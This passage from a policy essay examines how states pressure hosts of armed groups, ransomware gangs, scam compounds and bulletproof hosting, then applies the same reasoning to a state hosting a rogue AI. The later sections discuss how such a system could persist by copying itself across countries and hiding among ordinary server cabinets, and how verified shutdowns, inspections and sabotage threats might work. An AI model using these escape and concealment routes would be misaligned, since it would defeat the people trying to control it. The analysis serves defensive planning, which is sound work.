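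Pakistan first tried to use the Afghan Taliban as mediators with the Pakistani Taliban (TTP). They arranged talks in late 2021 and a ceasefire in 2022, which the TTP called off that November. Pakistan then turned to pressure. In October 2023 it announced that it would expel Afghans living in Pakistan without papers, and more than 800,000 Afghans had left by early 2025. It also repeatedly bombed what it called TTP hideouts in eastern Afghanistan. The Afghan Taliban reported that most of the dead were women and children.

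In October 2025 explosions hit Kabul, the Taliban blamed Pakistan, and the two armies fought along the border. Pakistan closed the crossings to trade, which badly hurt landlocked Afghanistan but also deprived Pakistani exporters of a market. Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire in Doha on 19 October. Further talks in Istanbul produced an agreement in principle to monitor the ceasefire and penalize violations, but the negotiations broke down in November. Pakistan wanted verifiable action against the TTP, and the Taliban replied that they could not be responsible for security inside Pakistan.

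Saudi Arabia and China later joined the mediation. Sputnik Afghanistan, a Russian state news service, reported in *A look at the peace talks between the Islamic Emirate and Pakistan* (2026) that by late August 2026 the two sides had held several rounds of talks in four countries without a tangible result.

### Why the Afghan Taliban protect the TTP

Afghanistan's Taliban government denies sheltering the TTP and accuses Pakistan of bombing civilians, Sputnik Afghanistan reported in July 2026. Taliban officials describe the TTP as Pakistan's internal problem. The blanket denial is not credible. UN sanctions monitors estimated in 2024 that the TTP had 6,000 to 6,500 fighters in Afghanistan, and reported that the Afghan Taliban did not consider it a terrorist group and felt they owed it a great deal.

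The Afghan Taliban are indebted to Pakistani militants from the border districts, who gave them shelter and recruits during the war against the United States. Many also fought beside them. TTP leaders swear allegiance to the Afghan Taliban's supreme leader. If the Taliban expelled the TTP at Pakistan's demand, they would be punishing loyal Muslims who want the kind of government the Taliban have set up. Some Taliban leaders may also value the TTP as a way to resist Pakistani influence. V is therefore high, and Pakistan could not replace most of it with money or trade.

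Acting against the TTP would also be dangerous for the Afghan Taliban. The TTP has thousands of experienced fighters, and some could defect to the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, which is at war with the Taliban. The Taliban's own soldiers might refuse to fight former comrades. This part of the Taliban's case deserves to be taken seriously, although they rarely make it in public because it would mean admitting that the TTP is in Afghanistan.

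The Afghan Taliban are far more able to act than Lebanon's government, because no rival armed force in Afghanistan compares with theirs. After their supreme leader banned opium growing in 2022, the UN found that cultivation fell by about 95 percent in a year. The ban shows that orders from the top reach remote districts, but it does not prove that the Afghan Taliban could disarm the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), because armed veterans are harder to coerce than opium farmers. Without a battle, the Afghan Taliban could at least deny the TTP weapons, money and permission to travel to the border.

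The Taliban appear to have taken some steps against the TTP. In September 2026 Pakistan welcomed China's mediation but complained that these measures had had only limited effect (Rahmati 2026, *Pakistan Welcomes China's Mediation but Says More Action Needed*). Pakistan has trouble judging such measures because the TTP also has fighters and supporters inside Pakistan and would continue some attacks even if Kabul cut it off completely. A list of specific steps, like the one Pakistan had to complete to leave the grey list, would be easier to check than a fall in attacks.

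Pakistan's pressure has also fallen mainly on people who do not decide whether to expel the Pakistani Taliban. Deported refugees, traders and villagers near the border suffer most. The Afghan Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, lives in Kandahar and cares little about foreign trade, as Mullah Omar did before him. Air strikes on Afghan territory make it more humiliating for him to comply. More strikes could eventually change his mind, but so far he has had reason to expect he can outlast them.

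In mid-September 2026 the Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said his government wanted to continue its dialogue with Pakistan, according to Geo News' *Taliban regime wants continued dialogue, cooperation with Pakistan, says spokesperson* (2026). An attack in the Pakistani city of Kohat strained the new effort almost immediately, according to Yousaf's *The Pak-Afghan deadlock* (2026). At the start of November Pakistan welcomed American mediation but insisted that meaningful talks required a clear Taliban commitment to act against armed groups, Dunya News' *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (2026) reported.

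Three weeks later, Yousaf (2026) reported in *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* that Kabul was likely to act on Pakistan's concerns. The report appeared in a Pakistani newspaper, and Pakistan's government benefits if the public believes its policy works. On 6 December, Pakistan was still asking for a counterterrorism working group under the Doha Forum, according to Ariana News' *Pakistan calls for counterterrorism working group as Qatar reaffirms support* (2026).

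## Pressure on states that shelter online crime

Online criminals shelter in foreign territory much as armed groups do, but they also need computers, electricity and network connections. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside the control of anyone entitled to control it, would need them too. A coercing state can therefore press the private firms that rent out servers and the suppliers of power and internet access, as well as the host government.

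Governments have tried all of these forms of pressure since 2021. Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang six months after an American demand, but cooperation ended about two months later. Cambodia has raided scam centers since July 2025, and many operators have moved to smaller sites or other countries. Thailand's power cut to scam centers in Myanmar took effect at once, but the lights were on again the same day. One hosting firm began moving to a new name within 24 hours of being sanctioned. Dutch police got the quickest and most complete result by seizing a firm's servers.

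### Russia and ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 groups based largely in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, the largest American pipeline system for refined oil products, and the meat producer JBS. A group called REvil also broke into servers of the software company Kaseya and used them to reach thousands of other companies.

After telephoning Vladimir Putin in July 2021, President Joe Biden said he expected Russia to act against ransomware operations on its soil, even ones the state did not sponsor, if the United States gave it enough information about who was responsible. PBS reported that he answered yes when asked whether there would be consequences. The demand was well made because Russia could comply without admitting involvement and could not claim ignorance. The two governments also had a joint working group on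 cybercrime.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced the arrest of 14 people accused of working for REvil. Its officers had searched more than two dozen addresses (Krebs on Security, 2022). The FSB said American agencies had requested the operation and supplied information on the group's leader (Interfax, *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*). American officials welcomed the arrests and said one of the men was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. Later that month Russia arrested four members of Infraud, another criminal organization (Saalman, *Developments in governance of cyberspace*).

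Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, and many experts thought it made the arrests to ease tension with Washington. Russia also gave up little by making them, since REvil had already shut down in 2021. In the inequality, this means that V, the group's value to the host, was low. Russia may also have hoped for a reward unrelated to ransomware.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks after the REvil arrests. Oleg Khramov, a Russian security official, told the newspaper Kommersant that the White House had withdrawn from the working group in March 2022 (TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*). By then the United States and its allies had imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for the war, and arresting more hackers would not have ended them. Complying on ransomware therefore did little to lower p2, the chance of punishment after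 complying. In December 2025 Khramov said cooperation could resume under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance if Washington wanted it (Interfax, 2025).

Only eight of the 14 suspects reached court. In October 2024 a military court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison (The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*). The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released immediately because of time already spent in detention. The court also confiscated three cars and more than $1 million. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reported that the case against these four concerned stolen payment cards, mostly American ones, and not the ransomware attacks that had led Biden to call Putin.

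### Which criminals Russia protects

*Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, argues that Russia is a safe haven only for criminals who are useful to it. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of three money-laundering services run by a Russian, Sergei Ivanov. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in rubles. A case that large would normally take much longer to prepare, so the company suspects that Russia had been watching the services for some time and acted when foreign pressure made them an embarrassment.

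Russia has treated the ransomware groups Conti and Trickbot more gently. German police named Vitalii Kovalev as their leader and put him on a European wanted list in 2025, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him by that autumn. In leaked chats, senior members discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence, and one appears to have passed along a list for military intelligence to review. These chats are weak evidence, since claiming powerful connections helps criminals' business. Still, the pattern resembles that in Pakistan, which handed over foreign al-Qaeda members but continued to shelter the Haqqani network.

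Ransomware groups also try not to harm the states that shelter them. Recorded Future found that they forbid their affiliates to attack Russia and other former Soviet states, and more recently other BRICS members such as China, India and Brazil. Russia therefore suffers little damage and has less reason of its own to stop them.

Russia does not extradite its own citizens, but the United States can still catch Russian suspects who travel. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reports that American authorities brought three Russians to the United States that summer to face separate cybercrime charges. Such extraditions take individuals out of the business but do not change the shelter Russia provides.

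### Scam compounds in Myanmar

Scam compounds are guarded complexes whose workers defraud people online, often by feigning romance and then recommending a fake investment. Many of the workers are trafficking victims who are forced to take part. Frontier Myanmar, a news magazine, cites a United States Institute of Peace estimate that Chinese-run scam networks in Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia earn tens of billions of dollars a year and use hundreds of thousands of workers.

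Some of the largest scam compounds, including KK Park and Shwe Kokko, grew up around Myawaddy, a town on Myanmar's border with Thailand. The Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's military government, controls the land. The government would have had to confront an ally during a civil war to close the compounds.

China, whose citizens were among the scam industry's main victims and workers, pressed Myanmar's government hard in 2023. *Thailand Cuts Power Supply to Criminal Hub After Request From Military Junta* (Strangio, 2023) reports that in June Thailand cut electricity to Shwe Kokko and a neighboring area at the Myanmar government's request. Thai authorities soon cut internet links too. The casinos that housed the scams looked closed from across the river, but Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* found that workarounds had kept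 the scams going.

China achieved more along its own border. In October 2023, three ethnic armed groups attacked Myanmar's army in the northeast and promised to wipe out the scam centers there. Many analysts believed China had tacitly approved the offensive out of frustration with Myanmar's government. In November, China's police ministry said authorities in Myanmar had handed over 31,000 suspects since September. The handovers depended on China's influence over both sides of the war. The compounds around Myawaddy, much farther from China, stayed open.

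### Thailand cuts the power

In January 2025 traffickers lured a Chinese actor to Thailand and took him to a compound in Myanmar, which caused an outcry in China. At 9 a.m. on 5 February Thailand cut electricity, internet access and fuel to five border areas. The Thai prime minister began an official visit to China hours later (Fortune, 2025). Thailand also banned the export of 11 products across the border, including generators, inverters, batteries and new mobile phones.

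A Thai security source said the power cut was meant to force Myanmar to act. The interior minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, sounded less ambitious, saying that the compounds might generate their own electricity but that nobody could now blame Thailand for supporting illegal acts (Thepgumpanat and Naing, Reuters).

Shwe Kokko was still lit up on the day Thailand cut power to Myanmar's scam centers, as a photograph in Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) shows. Within a week, electricity use there had dropped by 40 percent, according to The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025), which suggests that other sources were still supplying more than half the usual amount. A Border Guard Force officer said that people already relied on generators and solar panels because Thailand had been cutting power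 on and off for months (BenarNews' *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push*). His militia profited from the compounds, so he had a motive to play down the cut, but the photograph supports his account. Thailand's earlier, milder cuts had given the operators time to prepare.

The power cut hurt people without generators more than those who had them. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) described turmoil in households, hospitals and businesses. Lalita Hanwong, a scholar at Thailand's Kasetsart University, told Prachatai, a Thai news site, that the power lines also served temples and schools. She said many large buildings in Myanmar had their own generators because the supply was so unreliable.

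The cut may have been more effective at putting pressure on the militia than at shutting off computers. Over the next few weeks, the Border Guard Force and another militia released about 7,000 people from the compounds. A senior Chinese police official had also come to the border to press for action, so it is unclear how much of this was due to Thailand. The militias' concession also left the owners in place.

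### Satellite links, raids and demolition

After Thailand cut the internet cables, the compounds used more terminals from Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. In October 2025, more than eight months after the cut, SpaceX said it had disabled over 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. Prachatai reported that medical volunteers and news outlets in the country also depended on Starlink. SpaceX could keep most of these users connected because it can switch off individual terminals, whereas Thailand's power lines supplied whole towns.

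Myanmar's army raided KK Park that same month and then began blowing up its buildings. In November Thailand extradited She Zhijiang, the Chinese-born businessman behind Shwe Kokko, to China. From late 2025 the authorities in the region increasingly prosecuted financiers and managers as well as the people who carried out the scams, according to Prachatai's *KK Park and Shwe Kokko Demolished, but the Scammers Haven't Gone Anywhere* (2026). As the article's title indicates, the scam industry continued after the demolitions.

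### Cambodia's raids

Cambodia's government controls its territory far better than Myanmar's does, so weakness is a poor excuse for the scam compounds there. After years of foreign pressure, it began a crackdown in July 2025. That October, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labor. His company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, not the United States.

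In August 2026 Cambodia's government announced that no online scam compounds remained. Through October, the authorities raided 972 sites, deported 23,760 foreigners, jailed 5,032 suspects pending trial, revoked 18 casino licenses and froze more than $300 million in bank accounts, according to official totals in Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026).

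Amnesty International, by contrast, identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from better searching. Both the official figures and Amnesty's could be roughly accurate, since the official total may include many apartments and small offices, and Amnesty's count predates the last six months of raids. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Cambodia has not published a full list of the sites it raided (CNA, *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness*, 2026).

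Cambodian police closed buildings and arrested forced laborers but left most of the bosses alone, according to Mark Taylor, a consultant who formerly worked for the American aid agency in Cambodia. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026), which quotes Taylor, reports that some of those bosses moved into hotels and apartments in Cambodia, while others left for Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Nigeria. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners on suspicion of cybercrime in the first months of 2026.

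In June 2026, for example, one group rented a hotel in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa and brought its equipment and data there from Cambodia. It hired no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims to give the local police less reason to notice. In October the provincial police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen, and estimated that the group had taken nearly $2 million.

Armed groups also move when a host expels them, as the Palestinian fighters did in 1971, but scammers can move more cheaply. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to start. The operators buy used phones and computers, and rent stolen data, scripts and money laundering services from sellers on Telegram. They find trained recruits among the thousands of workers whom the raids left stranded without money or papers.

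Small operations still share suppliers, which governments can also target. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace for such suppliers, and a company in Phnom Penh that had built the marketplace's payment app, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog.

### Bulletproof hosting

Hosting firms rent out servers, and most shut down a customer's server after credible complaints of crime. "Bulletproof" hosting firms advertise that they ignore complaints and legal demands. Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) describes these firms as a digital safe haven.

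To stay online, a hosting firm that serves online criminals needs a building to house its servers, a block of internet addresses, and a larger network to carry its traffic. A regional registry records which company holds each block. If a government sanctions the company, the owners can register a new one and transfer the addresses to it. The registry then lists the new company's name, but the customers' servers can keep running at the same addresses.

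Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) tracked malicious activity on several of these networks before and after governments acted:

| Firm | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stark Industries, registered in Britain | European Union sanctions, May 2025 | A new brand by 29 May, with address blocks transferred to another company |
| Aeza, based in Russia | American sanctions, coordinated with Britain, 1 July 2025 | Address blocks began moving to a new Serbian company within 24 hours |
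| Two companies that took over Aeza's addresses | Further sanctions, 19 November 2025 | More malicious activity the next month; addresses moving to an Estonian company by 6 February 2026 |
| Media Land, based in Russia | American, British and Australian sanctions, 19 November 2025 | A sharp fall in malicious activity in December |
| CrazyRDP, with servers in the Netherlands | Dutch police seizure, 12 November 2025 | Website, networks and malicious activity all stopped |

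Stark had started reorganizing before it was sanctioned. Aeza's owners set up two replacement companies within days, and governments took four and a half months to sanction them. Silent Push, another security company, also saw Aeza's network move after the July sanctions. Media Land's decline is the best result for sanctions, but the evidence for it is a single month of data, and Recorded Future says only that the sanctions may have contributed.

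Arresting a firm's managers did not shut it down either. In April 2025 Russia detained Aeza's chief executive and two other leaders for hosting an online drug market. The Record reported that, according to the US Treasury, a part-owner kept the business running. Russia had acted against a crime it objected to, but the servers that foreign criminals rented kept running.

The seizure of CrazyRDP's servers worked because they were in the Netherlands, whose government was willing and able to take them without being coerced. Even so, the police took years to get to the seizure, which they completed in a day. The firm had appeared in more than 80 criminal investigations since 2022. Recorded Future's graph of the network ends with 2025 and so covers only the seven weeks after the seizure. Defhost, another firm, lost a block of addresses in the same international operation and quickly replaced it.

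The companies that carry these firms' traffic have faced less pressure. Aurologic, a German network provider, connected CrazyRDP and Aeza to the rest of the internet and kept serving Aeza after the sanctions. Recorded Future argues that such providers are unusually well placed to stop abuse but seldom act unless the law or the police compel them. Germany could presumably compel a company on its own soil far more easily than the United States could compel Russia. But a bulletproof firm might then buy its connection elsewhere, as the compounds in Myanmar did when they turned to Starlink.

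In 2026 governments used both seizure and sanctions against First VPN Service, a company that helped ransomware gangs hide their locations. European police took down its servers in May, and the United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned the company and its administrator in July (SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026)). Because its equipment was already gone, the company could not escape the sanctions simply by registering under another name.

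## Pressure on a state that hosts rogue AI computing

Investigators might one day trace a series of damaging attacks to an AI system that nobody controls, running in a data center in another country. The state under attack could then press the host government to shut the system down, as other states have pressed hosts to expel armed groups or close scam compounds. Such pressure seems most likely to work against a small state whose data centers depend on foreign companies and imported chips, and least likely to work against a nuclear power that runs its own data centers. The United States and China, which together have most of the world's computing power, are both nuclear powers.

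### What counts as hosting a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organization RAND, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control, in ways that neither developers nor users intended. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. A definition based on who is entitled to control the system would also cover a stolen model run by a criminal gang. The host state can arrest the gang, but if nobody controls the system, the state can act only against software and machines. If the host government takes control of the system, the dispute becomes an ordinary one about what that government does with it.

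*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This section concerns events that are both severe and persistent, because a government is unlikely to threaten another over a system that its operator can switch off within the hour.

As of December 2026, no government had been shown to have knowingly sheltered a rogue AI. Vermeer treats the problem as a scenario and names no such government. Lesser incidents are common. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a British institute's count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents by August 2026, including 306 in July. Its examples include an AI agent that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but none involves a government protecting such a system. A government that sheltered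 a rogue AI would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none exists.

Hosts would differ in what they know, what they can do and what they would lose:

| Host | Closest precedent | What might change its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the system is there | A country whose hosting firms unknowingly rent servers to criminals | Evidence that its own engineers can check |
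| Knows, but cannot find or stop the system | Egypt and the raids from Gaza before 1956 | Technical help and time |
| Profits from the system | Sudan, while bin Laden was building its roads | Losing more than it earns |
| Depends on the system | None that is close | A replacement for what the system does |

A host that doesn't know about the rogue AI system learns of it once another state sends good evidence. The host then has a legal duty to act, if the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case extends to data centers. A host that profits from the arrangement may pretend that it can't find the system, as some states that sheltered armed groups pretended to be too weak to act.

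A state that depends on the rogue AI it hosts would be a new kind of host. Pakistan relied on the Haqqanis for influence in Kabul, but not to run its power grid. In Vermeer's extreme scenario, the AI is highly integrated with key systems, so a government might have to choose between leaving it alone and going without electricity or banking for a time.

### Why expulsion is the wrong demand

Expelling Öcalan helped Turkey because he could be in only one place at a time. A host that expelled a rogue AI could leave it running in two countries, because sending a model abroad copies it and leaves the original in place. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

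The coercing state is more likely to demand a verified shutdown. The host would stop the system, secure or delete its copies, preserve any records of where else it had run, and let outsiders check. How hard this is to check depends on how much the host turns off. If a whole data center shuts down, its power use falls to almost nothing, which outsiders can easily confirm. If the host stops one program and leaves thousands of other customers' programs running, outsiders have to rely largely on the operator's records. A frightened coercing state will want the whole data center shut down, but the host will prefer to stop only the one program.

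A data center is easy to find, but a rogue AI running inside it could be harder to find than a training camp. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives estimates of about 751 megawatts of direct power and the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors for Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. A standard cabinet holds 32 processors, so one copy of a rogue AI that needed a full cabinet would occupy less than a hundredth of one percent of such a site. Aerial photographs can show a firing range, but a cabinet that runs a rogue AI looks like the cabinets next to it. The best evidence would be inside the building, where the host or the operator controls access.

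In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A state that threatens the wrong host loses time and credibility, and gives the next host reason to doubt its evidence.

One host's compliance may also achieve little if copies of the system are running in other countries. Suppose a system is running in ten countries and each government, acting independently, has a 90 percent chance of shutting down every copy on its territory. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The coercing state may therefore have to settle for keeping the system off large data centers, where it could do the most, while the search for smaller copies continues.

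### The terms of the host's choice

An able host complies when (p1 − p2) × C + R > V + A, and the AI case changes every term.

The chance of punishment for refusing, p1, depends on how well the coercing state can prove that the system is in the host state. The harm from punishment, C, is high for a country that buys its computing from abroad. Gupta (2026) reports in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and quotes two Carnegie Endowment researchers who put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at 90 percent.

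The chance that a host is punished even after complying, p2, may be the hardest term for the United States to lower. The United States already restricts chip exports because of commercial and military rivalry, so a host could suspect that a warning about a rogue AI was a pretext for holding its country back. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held with the Carnegie Endowment, found that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. When the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch." An honest host could also be blamed for a copy of the AI that arrived from elsewhere.

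The reward, R, could be replacement computing or access to the best AI models. The memo suggests that the United States could offer assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments. But the value of that offer depends on how far the state trusts the promise, so the doubts that raise p2 also reduce R.

V, the system's value to the host, includes rent, tax revenue and whatever useful work the system does. A government that doesn't believe the system is dangerous will overestimate V. The same memo reports that many middle powers and emerging economies see rogue AI agents as a remote concern, less pressing than their dependence on foreign technology. An attack on the host's own hospitals or banks would probably change its government's view quickly.

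A, the harm and expense of acting, includes lost service for innocent customers, engineers' time and any retaliation by the system itself. It grows while the host waits if more of the country comes to rely on the system.

Two invented examples show how differently these terms can add up. After the first row for each country in the table, each row changes only the terms mentioned in its description.

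| Case | p1 | p2 | C | R | V | A | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state, foreign-owned data center | 0.7 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 68 | 55 | Complies |
| Its ministries use the same building (A rises) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 68 | 90 | Refuses |
| Another country lends it computing (A falls) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 68 | 60 | Complies |
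| Nuclear power, its own data center | 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100 | Refuses |
| The threatened damage doubles (C rises) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 100 | Refuses |
| It concludes that the system endangers it (V falls) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | −50 | 40 | 20 | −10 | Complies |

### A small state with a foreign-owned data center

Suppose an American company owns the small state's only large data center and a rogue AI is running on rented servers there. Washington may not need to coerce the host, because it can go to the company. According to Gupta, the U.S. CLOUD Act lets the authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. The company's engineers can then look for the system and stop it.

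The host matters if it objects to the shutdown. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that data centers abroad operate under local law and governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. The small state could forbid the shutdown because its ministries, hospitals and banks use the same building. In the table, this raises A from 25 to 60, and the host refuses.

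Threatening more sanctions would be a clumsy way to deal with a host that wants to keep its hospitals running. Lending it computing for a few weeks would meet that need and cost little compared with a confrontation. India did something similar when it trained Bhutan's army and let Bhutan expel the armed groups itself.

Host states also have leverage. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, host states could use those sites against the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be expensive. Pakistan had similar leverage while NATO's supplies crossed its territory.

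### A nuclear power with its own data center

Now suppose the system runs in a government data center in a nuclear-armed state that has its own power stations and engineers and a growing supply of its own chips. No foreign company can switch the servers off. Other states could threaten an attack, but the host would doubt that they would risk nuclear war, so p1 is only 0.1. Doubling the threatened damage raises the left side from 20 to 30, still far below 100.

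The host's view of the system could make more difference than any threat. If other governments showed the host's leaders that the system was also getting into their own military networks, V could become negative, and the leaders would want to shut it down even if nobody threatened them. King Hussein reached a similar point in 1970, when the fighters he had tolerated had become a danger to his throne. The evidence would have to convince officials who distrust the country supplying it.

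Such a government might still hesitate if its army used the system, because turning it off would temporarily weaken the country. A rival could lower A by promising not to exploit this weakness, for example by pausing exercises near the border. Such a promise would be unusual in the middle of a crisis, so the two sides would do better to discuss it beforehand. The host's leaders might also believe that they could regain control of the system and keep it, and outside pressure is unlikely to change their minds in time.

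### Chips, cloud services and inspections

The United States could use its export licenses for advanced chips to punish a host that refused to shut down a rogue AI. It already uses them to limit China, and a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced American chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop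 customers from getting around export limits by renting computing in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

Withholding chips works slowly, because the chips already in place keep running, and it becomes less effective as the target finds alternatives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced American chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, a cut-off would still hurt China's progress.

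Cutting power would be faster. Unlike the scam compounds at Shwe Kokko, a site that draws hundreds of megawatts cannot run on a few generators. Some sites can run without the public grid, however. Brookings notes that American developers are building dedicated power plants beside their data centers. Shutting down such a site would mean cutting off its fuel supply, which the host usually controls too.

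Cloud companies can cut off a customer almost at once and without involving any government, but only on machines they operate. Gupta recalls that in 2022 Elon Musk decided not to activate Starlink near Crimea, and Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection and washed ashore. A company could be just as quick to stop a rogue AI, or to cut off a country by mistake.

Location checks would help exporters learn where their chips have gone. In one design, a server at a known place sends a chip a request and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This can reveal smuggling, but not what software the chip is running. It also works only on chips that have the feature, so governments would need to require it years before a crisis.

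Sanctions on a data center's owner would probably work better than sanctions on bulletproof hosting firms, because a large data center needs the same spare parts and cooling equipment even if the company changes its name. But the sanctions would also hurt all the data center's other customers, which may turn the host state's public against the coercing state.

An inspection agreement could set the terms of a verified shutdown in advance. Inspectors could compare the chips in a building with sales records, read its power meters and examine the operator's logs. Governments would worry about what else inspectors might see. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how states increasingly treat model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, as national security assets. Governments would find it easier to accept access to one building after a specified kind of incident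 than a general right to search, although inspectors would then miss a system running elsewhere.

### Threats of sabotage and attack

Under a 2025 proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, a state endangers its rivals if it comes close to dominating them through AI or to losing control of it. The rivals would respond by sabotaging the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centers. If every state expected this response, none would race ahead. The proposal mainly concerns states that are building powerful AI, so applying it to a host that has failed to stop a rogue system would extend its scope.

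Critics object that a missile launch is visible, whereas progress in AI is gradual and mostly secret, so neither side would know when it had crossed the line. A state that feared sabotage could also spread its computing across many sites or put it underground, and strikes on a nuclear power could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The objection about visibility is somewhat weaker here, because a rogue AI already causing damage is a clearer trigger than a rival's research. But striking a nuclear power would still risk war, and a strike on one building would not affect copies elsewhere. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for making the United States more resilient to whatever happens, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

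Iran has shown that attacking a data center is not difficult. On 1 March 2026 its drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. According to Help Net Security, Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged the third, in Bahrain. But Iranian state media claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. About a month later Iran named American technology companies, 18 by Gupta's count, as possible targets. It also threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates but did not attack it.

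The strikes are good evidence that data centers are fragile, and Brookings adds that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not hold off a sustained swarm of cheap drones. But the strikes are poor evidence about coercion, because none of these accounts mentions a demand that Bahrain or the Emirates could have met to stop them.

A state that broke into a foreign data center to delete a rogue AI would have little assurance that it was acting legally. Kurosaki explains that France and the African Union regard any unauthorized access by one state to another's networks as a violation of sovereignty. Japan and most Western states require physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions before they call it a violation. Britain does not yet accept that international law contains such a rule, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.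 Kurosaki is writing about the theft and corruption of AI systems, but the same positions would bear on such a break-in.

The intruding state could call its action a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal response to another state's breach of duty. That would be hard to argue if the host had not known about the system, because it would not have broken its duty. The intruding state could also plead necessity, but this requires a grave and imminent danger, and governments seldom accept the plea. A host that cannot stop the system may give foreign specialists permission to do the same work legally.

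### RAND's last-resort options

Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. The paper examines three options. It leaves out both local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and efforts to deter or persuade the AI.

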